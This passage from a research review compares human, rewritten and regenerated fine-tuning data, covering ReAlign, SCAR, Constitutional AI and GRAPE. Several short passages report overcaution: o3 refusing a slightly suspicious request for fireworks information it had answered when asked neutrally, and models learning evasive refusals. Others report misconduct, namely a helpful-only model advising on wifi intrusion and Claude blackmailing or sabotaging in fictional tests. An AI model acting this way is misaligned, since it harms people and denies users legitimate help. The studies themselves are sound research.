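The math results don't show whether ReAlign improved chat, for which the main scores come from judge models. GPT-3.5 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, and a version of GPT-3.5 had also rewritten the training answers, so the judge may have favored text that resembled its own. A second judge model, Auto-J, also scored the AlpacaEval answers. For Open-Platypus, Auto-J's average score fell from 4.93 to 4.81, while the GPT-3.5 win rate rose by 2.5 points. For No Robots, both measures rose.

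In the paper's only human comparison of chat answers, people and GPT-4 each judged the readability of answers from models trained on the original and the rewritten data. Both favored ReAlign overall on all three datasets, but people declared more ties. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was responding to surface format while people read more closely. GPT-4's instructions encouraged this by stating that a "well-organized" response is better.

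Later work gives more reason to distrust the judges. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judge models to rate answers overall and for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the evaluated models, the correlation with the overall rating, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style drove the overall ratings, because a judge's favorable overall assessment of an answer may have raised its style rating.

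In a more direct second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of one strong model and measured how much its score fell. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by only 13%. The team used a single benchmark and had GPT-4o mini make most of the alterations, so they caution against assuming that every judge-based benchmark behaves this way.

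*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of layout alone by giving five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 0.40, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Making the judges reason step by step before deciding reduced the bias for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude but did not remove it.

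Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four most biased judges. With so few human judgments, the true human rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, but even 10 points higher would be below the rates of those four judges.

By a rough calculation, such a bias could account for all of ReAlign's AlpacaEval gain on No Robots. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the layout of the model's answers, and only in 15.9% of them, the same share as in the training set. To raise the overall win rate by 3.9 points, the new layout would have to raise the win rate on those answers by about 24 points. For answers of equal content, that corresponds to a bias score of about 0.49, between Llama 3.3's and Claude Sonnet 4's. Real answers usually differ in content as well, which would weaken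 the effect. Nobody has measured this bias for ReAlign's own judges. Greater length is a less likely explanation, because rewriting did not increase the average length of the No Robots answers.

The problem extends beyond markdown. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces a benchmark that rewrites research proposals without changing their ideas, and reports that style affects judges' evaluations. Rich formatting and fake references sway people as well as models, according to earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The human comparison still supports a modest gain in readability from ReAlign, but the other chat scores cannot distinguish better answers from answers that suit the judge.

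### Written principles for borderline requests

"Rejecting", one of ReAlign's 46 types, covers requests that exceed a model's abilities or break ethical or legal rules. Its format can specify how to word a refusal. But ChatGPT has to preserve the meaning of the original answer, so it should not turn a harmful answer into a refusal, even if most other authors would have refused. The written rules can settle such disagreements about when to refuse only if they cover content as well as layout.

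Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already tried this at Anthropic, with answers from a model rather than from people. They gave a chat model that they had trained only to be helpful prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer and to rewrite the answer without that material. In its revision, the model described the plan as an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

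The team wrote 16 principles, each with a request for a critique and a request for a revision. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. It sometimes wrote a revision when asked for a critique, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to its prompt. They used this procedure on 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers to preserve its usefulness.

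The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions scored higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness, as rated by a model trained on human preferences. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models revised about as well without them, but the team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. The largest improvement came in a later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers using written principles.

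Bai and colleagues particularly wanted to avoid curt refusals. In the company's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the models learned to give them. The revised answers were rarely evasive and usually explained the model's objection. For the new evaluation, the team told crowdworkers to prefer such explanations when two answers were equally harmless, so the ratings partly reflect the changed instructions.

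In the earlier example of a request that 60% of authors would refuse, this procedure replaces their separate judgments with one model's reading of the principles. The answers still vary because the principles vary at random and the model samples at temperature 1. The researchers wanted some variety because they expected it to help the model explore during reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc and think a wider group of people should redevelop them.

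Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since described training data that models write under such rules. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training of GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. For GPT-5's SFT data, a model reads the relevant safety policy with each prompt and either answers fully, gives only general guidance, or refuses and suggests an alternative. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and the policy text does not appear in the training prompt. This method regenerates responses under written rules, much like Llama 2's safety context distillation.

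To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to comply or refuse and the other to use the three kinds of response. The second model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which bare refusals get the lowest mark and concrete alternatives raise the score. The experiment also changed the reinforcement learning stage, where the method mainly operates, so it does not show how much the SFT answers contributed.

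Anthropic announced in January 2026 that its Claude models use the company's current constitution to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit its values. The company describes this as having grown out of Constitutional AI, but it has replaced the list of separate principles with a longer document that explains its reasons, because models can apply specific rules poorly in situations the rules did not anticipate.

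*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues), which Anthropic published in May 2026, directly measured the effect of rewriting. The researchers created conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in about 1% of cases with the full procedure and 19% without the final rewriting step.

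Kutasov and colleagues think the data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct choices. A related experiment, using training situations similar to the tests, supports this explanation. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The team also had the model write responses under added instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, and again kept only examples of good behavior. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3% with the best set of instructions.

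## SCAR: human, rewritten and regenerated answers compared

ReAlign's results left open whether consistency itself helps. *SCAR* tests this more directly. Its researchers gathered human, rewritten and regenerated answers to the same prompts, measured how much the answers in each set varied, and fine-tuned a model on each set. They conclude that when sets are similar in quality, the more consistent one produces a better model. Their results partly support this, but the sets also differed in other ways.

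### Form and surprisal

SCAR divides style into two parts. Linguistic form is the way an answer presents its content, including function words (such as "the" and "because"), sentence length, punctuation, headings and bullet points. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the prompt. For example, a tomato soup recipe that starts with strawberries is more surprising than one that starts with tomatoes, whatever the layout.

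The main measure of form is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The researchers apply it to function words and give it as a percentage, so an answer with 40 function words, 20 of them different, scores 50. They measure surprisal as the perplexity of the answer given the prompt, calculated with Llama-3-8B. A set of answers counts as consistent when these scores have a small standard deviation, whether the scores are high or low.

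Neither measure isolates the property it is meant to measure. The type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer and words repeat, so it varies widely across a mixture of short and long answers even if one person wrote them all. Perplexity depends on wording as well as content. The researchers estimate that function words explain only 4% of the variance in perplexity, but the same method gives 284% for content words, so these figures are not shares of a whole.

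### How the comparison worked

The researchers started with 10,000 questions and answers from Stack Exchange for code and LIMA's 1,000 examples for open questions. GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, listed from strongest to weakest, each produced a rewritten and a regenerated answer to every prompt. The paper calls the rewritten answers "referenced" and the regenerated ones "direct".

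To study form separately, the researchers needed rewritten answers about as surprising as the human ones, so they dropped every prompt for which any rewritten answer's perplexity differed too much from the human answer's. This left 944 code examples and 407 open ones. The code results therefore come from less than a tenth of the original questions, those for which all three generators could restate the human answer without making it much more or less predictable.

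GPT-4 rated 100 answers from each set for helpfulness and correctness. The target models, CodeLlama-7B for code and Llama-3-8B for open questions, were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

### Results on code

Pass@1 is the share of programming problems a model solves in one attempt. The table gives the average over Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. Running the code determines the score, so no judge model affects the result.

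| Training answers | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Correctness rating | Average Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.23 | 0.33 | 3.70 | 26.56 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten | 8.16 | 0.33 | 3.70 | 29.82 |
| GPT-3.5, regenerated | 8.14 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 31.00 |
| Llama-2-70B, rewritten | 11.90 | 0.36 | 3.54 | 29.82 |
| Llama-2-70B, regenerated | 13.52 | 0.28 | 2.71 | 30.89 |
| Llama-2-13B, rewritten | 7.46 | 0.27 | 2.68 | 26.61 |
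| Llama-2-13B, regenerated | 8.86 | 0.28 | 1.70 | 26.42 |

The paper's best evidence that consistency helps comes from comparing human answers with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. The spread of the type-token ratio was two thirds lower in the rewrites, while the spread of perplexity and the correctness rating were the same. Training on the rewrites raised Pass@1 by 3.3 points. Average perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.84, so the rewrites were apparently no more familiar to a language model, although these perplexities come from Llama-3-8B and not the target model.

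However, rewriting also changed the average style. The mean type-token ratio fell from 62 to 32, and the mean sentence length, which probably includes code, fell from 124 words to 46. The model may have improved because the new style suited the test better, rather than because the answers were more alike. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed equally uniform answers close to the average human style, for example from a single programmer.

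The human answers were also a poor baseline. A public leaderboard lists CodeLlama-7B at 29.98 on the Python test before fine-tuning. The model scored 23.45 after training on the 944 human answers and 28.58 after training on GPT-3.5's rewritten versions. If the leaderboard used comparable settings, both sets made the model worse at Python, and rewriting mainly made the decline smaller. The researchers blame the low score after training on human answers on the small number of examples.

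Rewritten and regenerated answers share the generator's form, so comparing them should show the effect of more consistent surprisal. On code, the comparison shows little effect. With GPT-3.5, the spread of perplexity fell only from 0.33 for rewritten answers to 0.30 for regenerated ones. Almost all of the 1.2-point gain came from Python, where Pass@1 rose from 28.58 to 33.00, a difference of about seven of the test's 164 problems. Scores in the other three languages changed by less than a point, and two of them fell.

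A second run, without the filter, is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. With all 10,000 code examples, Pass@1 was 31.65 for human answers and 31.66 for GPT-3.5's rewritten answers. Yet rewriting reduced the spread of the type-token ratio from 22.27 to 7.95 and that of perplexity from 1.41 to 0.31, and GPT-4 rated the rewritten answers slightly higher on both scales. The only gain was in the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, which rose from 46.63% to 48.82%. Regenerated answers were only slightly more consistent than rewritten ones, with spreads of 7.75 and 0.28, but they raised Pass@1 to 35.11.

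So on the larger set, regeneration probably helped for a reason other than consistency. A forum answer often points out the mistake in the asker's code, and a faithful rewrite does the same. A generator given only the question may be more likely to write a complete program, which the tests require. SCAR does not examine this possibility.

### Results on open questions

For open questions, the score is a win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval prompts, statistically corrected for answer length. Llama-3-70B-chat was the only judge.

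| Training answers | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Correctness rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.49 | 1.53 | 4.14 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten | 18.43 | 1.52 | 4.00 | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5, regenerated | 16.06 | 0.64 | 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Llama-2-70B, rewritten | 16.51 | 1.45 | 4.11 | 3.96% |
| Llama-2-70B, regenerated | 15.63 | 0.42 | 4.22 | 6.25% |
| Llama-2-13B, rewritten | 13.64 | 1.19 | 3.89 | 3.77% |
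| Llama-2-13B, regenerated | 14.22 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 6.22% |

Rewriting with GPT-3.5 nearly doubled the win rate, but it is unclear how much more consistent the form became. The spread of the type-token ratio fell only slightly, and the spread of a related measure that depends less on length rose from 4.38 to 6.04. Sentence length, punctuation and layout did become more uniform. But the average number of punctuation marks per answer also fell from about 65 to 14, which suggests that GPT-3.5 cut many answers severely. In the paper's example, a long human answer about FIFA and instant replay quotes FIFA's president and describes its later adoption of goal-line technology. The rewritten version keeps only the opening arguments, in one paragraph.

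Regeneration has a clearer effect here than on code. With GPT-3.5, the spread of perplexity fell from 1.52 to 0.64 and the win rate rose by two points. Average perplexity also fell, from 4.02 to 2.51, and lower values generally vary less. Relative to the average, the spread fell by about a third.

The result is hard to interpret because ranking the seven training sets by spread of perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by average perplexity. Llama-3-8B was used to measure perplexity and was also the model being fine-tuned, so the most consistent sets were also the most familiar to it. Familiarity is a serious alternative explanation, since *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that low perplexity under the base model predicts good results better than answer length or topic similarity does.

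The win rates are also very low, and even the best model lost about 94% of its comparisons. The researchers used 2,500 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, and the larger differences are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. But the paper gives only one score per training set, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if training were repeated. The researchers defend their judge on the grounds that it agreed with people 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. A judge can agree with people that often and still favor a certain style, as the tests of markdown showed.

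### The weak generator

Llama-2-13B-chat wrote consistent answers, but GPT-4 rated many of them poor. Llama's regenerated code answers scored 1.70 for correctness, compared with 3.70 for the human answers. Training on the regenerated answers gave a Pass@1 of 26.42, compared with 26.56 for the human ones. The researchers infer that consistency can't make up for a large loss of quality.

That seems right, though the results don't show how large the loss has to be. Llama-2-70B-chat's regenerated code answers also scored a full point below the human ones for correctness, yet Pass@1 rose by 4.3 points. The weak generator's average also combines opposite effects. Compared with human answers, its regenerated answers raised the target model's Python score by almost five points but lowered its scores in the other languages by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

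On open questions, the weak generator's regenerated answers did surprisingly well as training data. GPT-4 rated them below the human answers and well below GPT-3.5's, but the model trained on them won 6.22% of its comparisons, while the model trained on GPT-3.5's answers won 5.67%. This could be because mistakes in a few hundred examples do little harm, as the superficial alignment hypothesis implies. But the fine-tuned model could also have picked up bad habits that the judge missed and the code tests would detect.

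The judge was a Llama model and may also have been biased toward its own model family. Both Llama generators beat GPT-3.5 by 0.1 to 0.6 points, with rewritten and with regenerated answers. A test of factual accuracy would help to choose between the explanations, but the paper reports none for these seven models.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which used much stronger models, also found that a better generator does not always produce a better student. Several generators answered the same prompts. Kimi K3 scored highest of the generators on the benchmark (27.0), but the student trained on its answers scored lowest of the students (19.7). A middle-ranking generator produced the best student (22.8).

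### Selecting consistent answers

The researchers then built a ranker, which looks for answers in an existing dataset that are already in a consistent style. It is a small neural network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score R(x, y). For training, they gave it human, rewritten and regenerated answers to the same prompts and told it to prefer regenerated to rewritten and rewritten to human. Each pair, with ya the answer that should score higher and yb the other, contributes the loss

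max(0, α − R(x, ya) + R(x, yb))

The loss is zero once the score of ya exceeds the other answer's score by at least the margin α. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.4, the loss is 0.4. A pair contributes to the loss only if GPT-3.5 rates both answers above a quality threshold. A further loss term encourages the ranker to represent form and surprisal separately. The trained ranker then scores every example in a new dataset, and the developer keeps the top few percent.

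The ranker scores each answer separately, even though consistency is a property of a set of answers. In effect, it has learned to measure how closely an answer resembles GPT-3.5's, and the selected answers are alike because they all resemble GPT-3.5's.

The quality threshold matters most when the ranker learns from a poor generator. In one test, a ranker trained on answers written by Llama-2-13B-chat selected an eighth of a set of human code answers. The model trained on that selection scored 30.29 on Python with the threshold and 27.93 without it. SCAR reports that such a ranker tends to choose answers that are consistent but wrong or unhelpful. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, removing the threshold made little difference.

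Selecting data with SCAR gave modest gains on human-written answers. Fine-tuning on the quarter of 20,000 Stack Exchange answers that SCAR selected gave an average Pass@1 of 31.0, compared with 30.6 for a random quarter and 31.5 for the full set. For open questions, fine-tuning on SCAR's top tenth of 10,000 human-written Dolly examples gave a win rate of 2.67%, compared with 2.13% for a random tenth and 2.34% for the full set.

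The ranker did much better on a mixture of GPT-3.5 answers from different sources, where its top tenth raised the win rate from 3.64% to 6.61%. But taking the longest tenth gave the same 6.61%. The researchers argue that length is a marker of style, because one of the sources consistently had longer answers. That may be true, but the result doesn't show that the ranker detects anything subtler than length. When GPT-3.5 had written every answer under the same instructions, the ranker usually came within one to three points of random selection, as the researchers expected for a pool that was already consistent.

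The best-known result concerns OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers had fine-tuned it on about 320,000 examples. That version had a win rate of 3.86%. Training on the ranker's best 2,500 examples (0.7% of the data, according to the paper) raised it to 4.08%, a difference well within sampling error. Training on the best 5,000 raised it to 5.64%, a more convincing gain. The paper doesn't include random subsets of the same size, so fewer examples or different training settings could account for some of the gain. With the smaller sets, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 38.60% to between 25% and 27%, about what guessing among four options would give. The test counted only exact matches with the correct answer, so part of the drop may be due to answers in the wrong format.

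An independent comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, included the SCAR ranker as one of several baselines and found that it had no general advantage over random selection. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, trained two models that had already been instruction-tuned, and averaged five runs. The ranker beat random selection in four of the six pairings of dataset and model, but its largest gain was 1.9 points and its largest loss was 3.7, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. On coding tests alone, it did worse than random selection in five of the six. Two of the datasets consist largely of machine-written answers, where *SCAR* predicts little benefit, and the benchmarks mostly measured reasoning, knowledge and code, not chat.

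### Later evidence on mixed writers

If inconsistency between writers harms training, answers from several generators should work worse than answers from one. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 models answer the same large set of user prompts, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from single models and from blends. A blend performed almost exactly as expected from its parts, so mixing generators neither helped nor hurt. However, different models' answers were unusually similar, so answers from a blend of generators may vary much less than answers from a group of people.

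*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) argues for variety over consistency, on the grounds that a single generator leads the target model to overfit to a narrow style of explanation. After SFT, the model trained on one generator's answers scored 72 and 59 on two telecommunications tests, against 68 and 42 for the model trained on a mixture. After reinforcement learning, the mixture-trained model was ahead, with 75 on both tests against 65.2 and 72.9. The mixture also used answers tailored to each type of task, so the number of generators was not the only difference.

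Some evidence from narrower tasks supports consistency. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) studied problems that, unlike the prompts in a chat dataset, can all be solved by the same series of steps. It concluded that the pattern of reasoning in the training answers matters more than their number or quality. On a task of matching numbers by meaning, training on 1,000 human explanations followed by reinforcement learning gave 91.8% accuracy, and using 10,000 gave 92.3%.

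Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, offer a way to think about when variation does harm. For a fixed model, N prompts and K answers per prompt, the variance of the measured training loss is

Vx / N + Vy|x / (NK)

where Vx is the variation in loss from prompt to prompt and Vy|x the variation between answers to the same prompt. More consistent answers make Vy|x smaller. But a developer can also reduce the second term by keeping several different answers to each prompt, or by adding prompts. This might help to explain why rewriting improved code results with 944 examples and not with 10,000, although the larger set also contained different kinds of questions.

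In their experiments, Amin and colleagues favored the second approach. Training on more answers per prompt lowered the loss on unseen reference answers for all seven models they tested. In a more controlled test, they fixed the number of training pairs and gave four paraphrases of each prompt either distinct answers or near-duplicates. The loss was 1.616 with distinct answers and 1.630 with near-duplicates. The difference is small, and a model scores better on this measure when it covers the range of valid answers. *SCAR* instead measures whether a single answer passes a test or scores well with a judge, and a model can improve at that while covering less of the range.

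## GPT-4 and Claude solutions in place of human ones

On open questions, SCAR's most consistent training answers were also the easiest for its target model to predict. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, treat such familiarity to the target model as a main reason machine-written answers often make better training data than human ones. They propose that text from other language models is more familiar to a model than human text, and that a model learns better from familiar text. They measure familiarity by a response's perplexity under the target model before fine-tuning.

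### Worked solutions by people and by models

The experiments used five datasets in which people had written out their reasoning or code: GSM8K, the algebra problems in MATH, ECQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and the programming problems in MBPP and HumanEval. The first three provided 1,000 training examples each, MBPP provided 374, and HumanEval provided 82. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 answered the same questions without seeing the human solutions, although the researchers gave them the correct option for ECQA. The researchers then fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on each task after training on that task.

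| Task | Untrained | Human solutions | GPT-4 solutions | Claude solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| MATH algebra | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| ECQA | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| HumanEval | Not reported | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| MBPP | Not reported | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |

On GSM8K, training on human solutions raised Mistral's accuracy by about two points, while training on GPT-4's solutions raised it by 18. The choice of writer also affected accuracy on tasks outside the training set. Training on human algebra solutions caused forgetting, lowering Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%. Mistral is unlikely to have learned much grade-school arithmetic from a thousand algebra problems, so it probably learned a more reliable way to write out solutions.

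Human solutions worked about as well as model-generated ones, or better, in several comparisons, mostly with Llama-2. On MBPP, Llama-2 scored 20.0% with human solutions, 20.2% with GPT-4's and 20.4% with Claude's. On HumanEval, it scored 14.6% with human solutions and 14.0% with Claude's, a difference of one problem. After training on algebra, its GSM8K accuracy was 36.0% with human solutions, 35.0% with GPT-4's and 31.7% with Claude's. Mistral also did better on GSM8K after training on human HumanEval solutions (36.3%) than on GPT-4's (31.3%).

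Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models and averaged three runs. On GSM8K, Llama 3 scored 67.8% with human solutions and 81.6% with GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5 scored nearly the same with both (89.9% and 89.7%), presumably because it could already solve most of the problems. When a dataset gives only the correct option and no reasoning, training on that label can work better than training on model-written explanations. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, Mistral scored 77.2% with labels and at most 67.4% with explanations. However, training on labels hurt performance on other tasks more.

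### More detail or more familiar wording

GPT-4's GSM8K solutions were about 40% longer than the human ones, so extra detail might explain their advantage. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions into detailed steps while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. They also tried plain rewriting and longer solutions in GPT-4's own style. The table shows the results for Mistral on GSM8K.

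| Training solutions | Perplexity | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.54 | 129 | 43.4% |
| GPT-4, regenerated | 2.35 | 180 | 59.7% |
| GPT-4, step by step in its own style | 2.27 | 283 | 57.4% |
| GPT-4, human solution expanded into detailed steps | 2.59 | 315 | 50.6% |
| GPT-4, human solution rewritten | 4.77 | 157 | 47.1% |
| Claude, regenerated | 2.36 | 156 | 58.6% |
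| Claude, human solution rewritten | 2.90 | 160 | 61.4% |

The model scored 50.6% when trained on the expanded human solutions and 59.7% when trained on GPT-4's plain answers, which were much shorter. GPT-4's step-by-step solutions were almost as long as the expanded human ones and gave 57.4%. Detail alone therefore does not explain the gap, and something in the human solutions that remained after the expansion lowered the score. Ren and colleagues attribute the lower score to unfamiliar style.

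Their perplexity figures only weakly support that. The expanded solutions were barely less predictable than the plain answers. GPT-4's rewriting made the human solutions slightly less predictable but raised accuracy by almost four points. Claude's rewriting, the best training set, had higher perplexity than most of the others. Across all 11 training sets for this task, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy is only about −0.39, where −1 would mean that accuracy always rose as perplexity fell.

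Another experiment kept the generator the same. The team had a model paraphrase each machine-written answer, then put the version with the lower perplexity for the target model in one training set and the other version in a second. The low-perplexity set did better in all 12 combinations of generator, target model and task, though sometimes by a very small margin. When Mistral was trained on GPT-4's answers, the low-perplexity set gave 60.0% accuracy on GSM8K and 30.3% on algebra, compared with 54.7% and 23.1% for the other set.

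These sets may have differed in more than familiarity. In all six comparisons that used Claude's answers, the low-perplexity set gave exactly the same accuracy as the unparaphrased answers, so it probably consisted almost entirely of originals. If so, the comparison shows that paraphrases make worse training data, perhaps because they introduce mistakes or put equations into words. On GSM8K, GPT-4's high-perplexity answers had a higher perplexity under Mistral than the human solutions (5.58 against 4.54) but still gave higher accuracy (54.7% against 43.4%), so about two thirds of GPT-4's 16-point advantage remained.

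### The target model restates the human solutions

A strong generator may supply better reasoning as well as more familiar wording. To remove the advantage of better reasoning, Ren and colleagues had Mistral restate the human solutions, with two of its own correct answers as examples of style. They dropped any example whose restated solution did not end in the correct answer, which left 73.7% of the examples for GSM8K, 91.2% for ECQA and 24% for algebra.

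GSM8K accuracy rose from 43.4% with the human solutions to 51.0% with Mistral's restatements, despite the smaller training set. This gain was nearly half as large as the gain from GPT-4's solutions. On ECQA, accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 69.0%. On algebra it fell from 20.6% to 19.6%, but the restated set had only about 240 examples, and the human solutions to the same problems gave 17.4%. The differences on ECQA and algebra could be due to chance. The test covers only Mistral because Llama-2 could not restate solutions reliably.

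The team also trained Mistral on correct answers it had produced without seeing the human solutions. These worked better on algebra (25.7%) but much worse on ECQA (58.6%). The team found that many of the ECQA answers had reached the correct option through poor reasoning.

### Why low perplexity is an imperfect guide

Because perplexity depends on a response's exact wording, Ren, Chen and Liu suggest a broader definition of the familiarity F of a response ŷ:

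F(ŷ) = Σ p(y | x) s(y, ŷ)

The sum runs over the responses y that the target model might give, and s measures how similar in meaning each is to ŷ. If s counts only identical responses, F is the probability of ŷ. If s also counts responses with similar meanings, a solution can be familiar even if the model would usually phrase it differently, and perplexity then overstates how unfamiliar it is.

Repetition, by contrast, lowers perplexity. Suppose the tokens of a 100-token answer have an average surprisal of 2 bits, which is a perplexity of 4. If the answer then repeats itself almost word for word, the second 100 tokens might average only 0.2 bits. The average for the whole text is then 1.1 bits, a perplexity of about 2.1, although the model is less likely to write it than the short version. The researchers saw this effect on ECQA, where deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.94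 under Mistral and GPT-4o's plain ones had 5.55. When they put an example of the plain style in the prompt, the order reversed, with 5.62 for the redundant answers and 4.77 for the plain ones.

Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, uses an answer from the target model as a style example. The model first answers a different question from the same task, and the researchers put that answer in the prompt with an instruction to follow its style. They then calculate the perplexity of the candidate response, average the result over 50 questions, and choose the generation method with the lowest score. Across 16 tasks and three target models, average accuracy was 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average method and about 63.5% for always using Claude. The gain is modest, and the methods hardly differed on many tasks.

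Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not show whether a solution is worth learning from. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B on solutions to competition math problems, mostly written by a larger Gemma model. They reported the highest test accuracy the model reached during training.

| Training solutions | Loss at the start of training | Highest accuracy |
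|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17% |
| Machine, correct final answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Machine, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| Machine, deliberately flawed throughout | 0.59 | 8% |

The first three rows fit the familiarity hypothesis, since training on machine solutions worked better than training on correct human ones, even when the machine answers were wrong. Chandra and colleagues point out that many of the wrong solutions contained mostly valid steps. The fully flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, were just as familiar but did far more harm than good. Having the larger Gemma paraphrase the human solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 20%, although the solutions' perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87.

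A model may also learn little from very predictable text. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes a measure based on a token's rank among the model's predictions divided by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Good training text should have a low ratio, which means the model ranks the tokens highly without giving them very high probabilities. With natural logarithms, a top-ranked token with a probability of 90% scores 9.5, while one with a probability of 30% scores 0.8.

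### GRAPE: choosing the answer the target model finds most likely

If familiarity matters, a developer can use it to choose among existing answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) do this with GRAPE, a method described in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. For each prompt, they collect answers from several models, calculate the probability p(y | x) of each answer under the target model, and keep the most likely one. Taken literally, this rule favors short answers, because each additional token lowers the answer's probability. The description of the method includes no correction for length.

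In the first experiment, six models answered about 80,000 math, coding and logic prompts, and the team kept the responses with correct final answers. Training on GRAPE's selection gave higher average scores than training only on answers from the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-405B. The averages were 36.3 against 32.7 for Mistral-7B, 41.5 against 38.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 56.7 against 42.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. The team then applied GRAPE to public instruction data. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the most likely answers gave an average of 35.9, and training on random ones gave 32.8. The least likely answers apparently gave 30.8, though the results table labels that row "Highest", presumably meaning highest perplexity. The order was the same for the other two target models.

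GRAPE also worked with a single generator. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral on the selected ones. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 28.1%, compared with 25.8% after training on an existing set of Qwen answers. But when they fine-tuned a model and then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the fine-tuned model's answers, the average score was 4 to 7 points lower than with the original training data. They attribute the decline to reduced diversity.

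Later work on reasoning models also favors answers that suit the target model. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared nine generators and found that the more accurate ones did not consistently produce more accurate students. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports better results from a target model's own reasoning than from reasoning by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a strong generator and the target model take turns within each response, with the generator writing the tokens that carry the reasoning and the target model writing the mainly stylistic ones.

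### Telling familiarity from consistency

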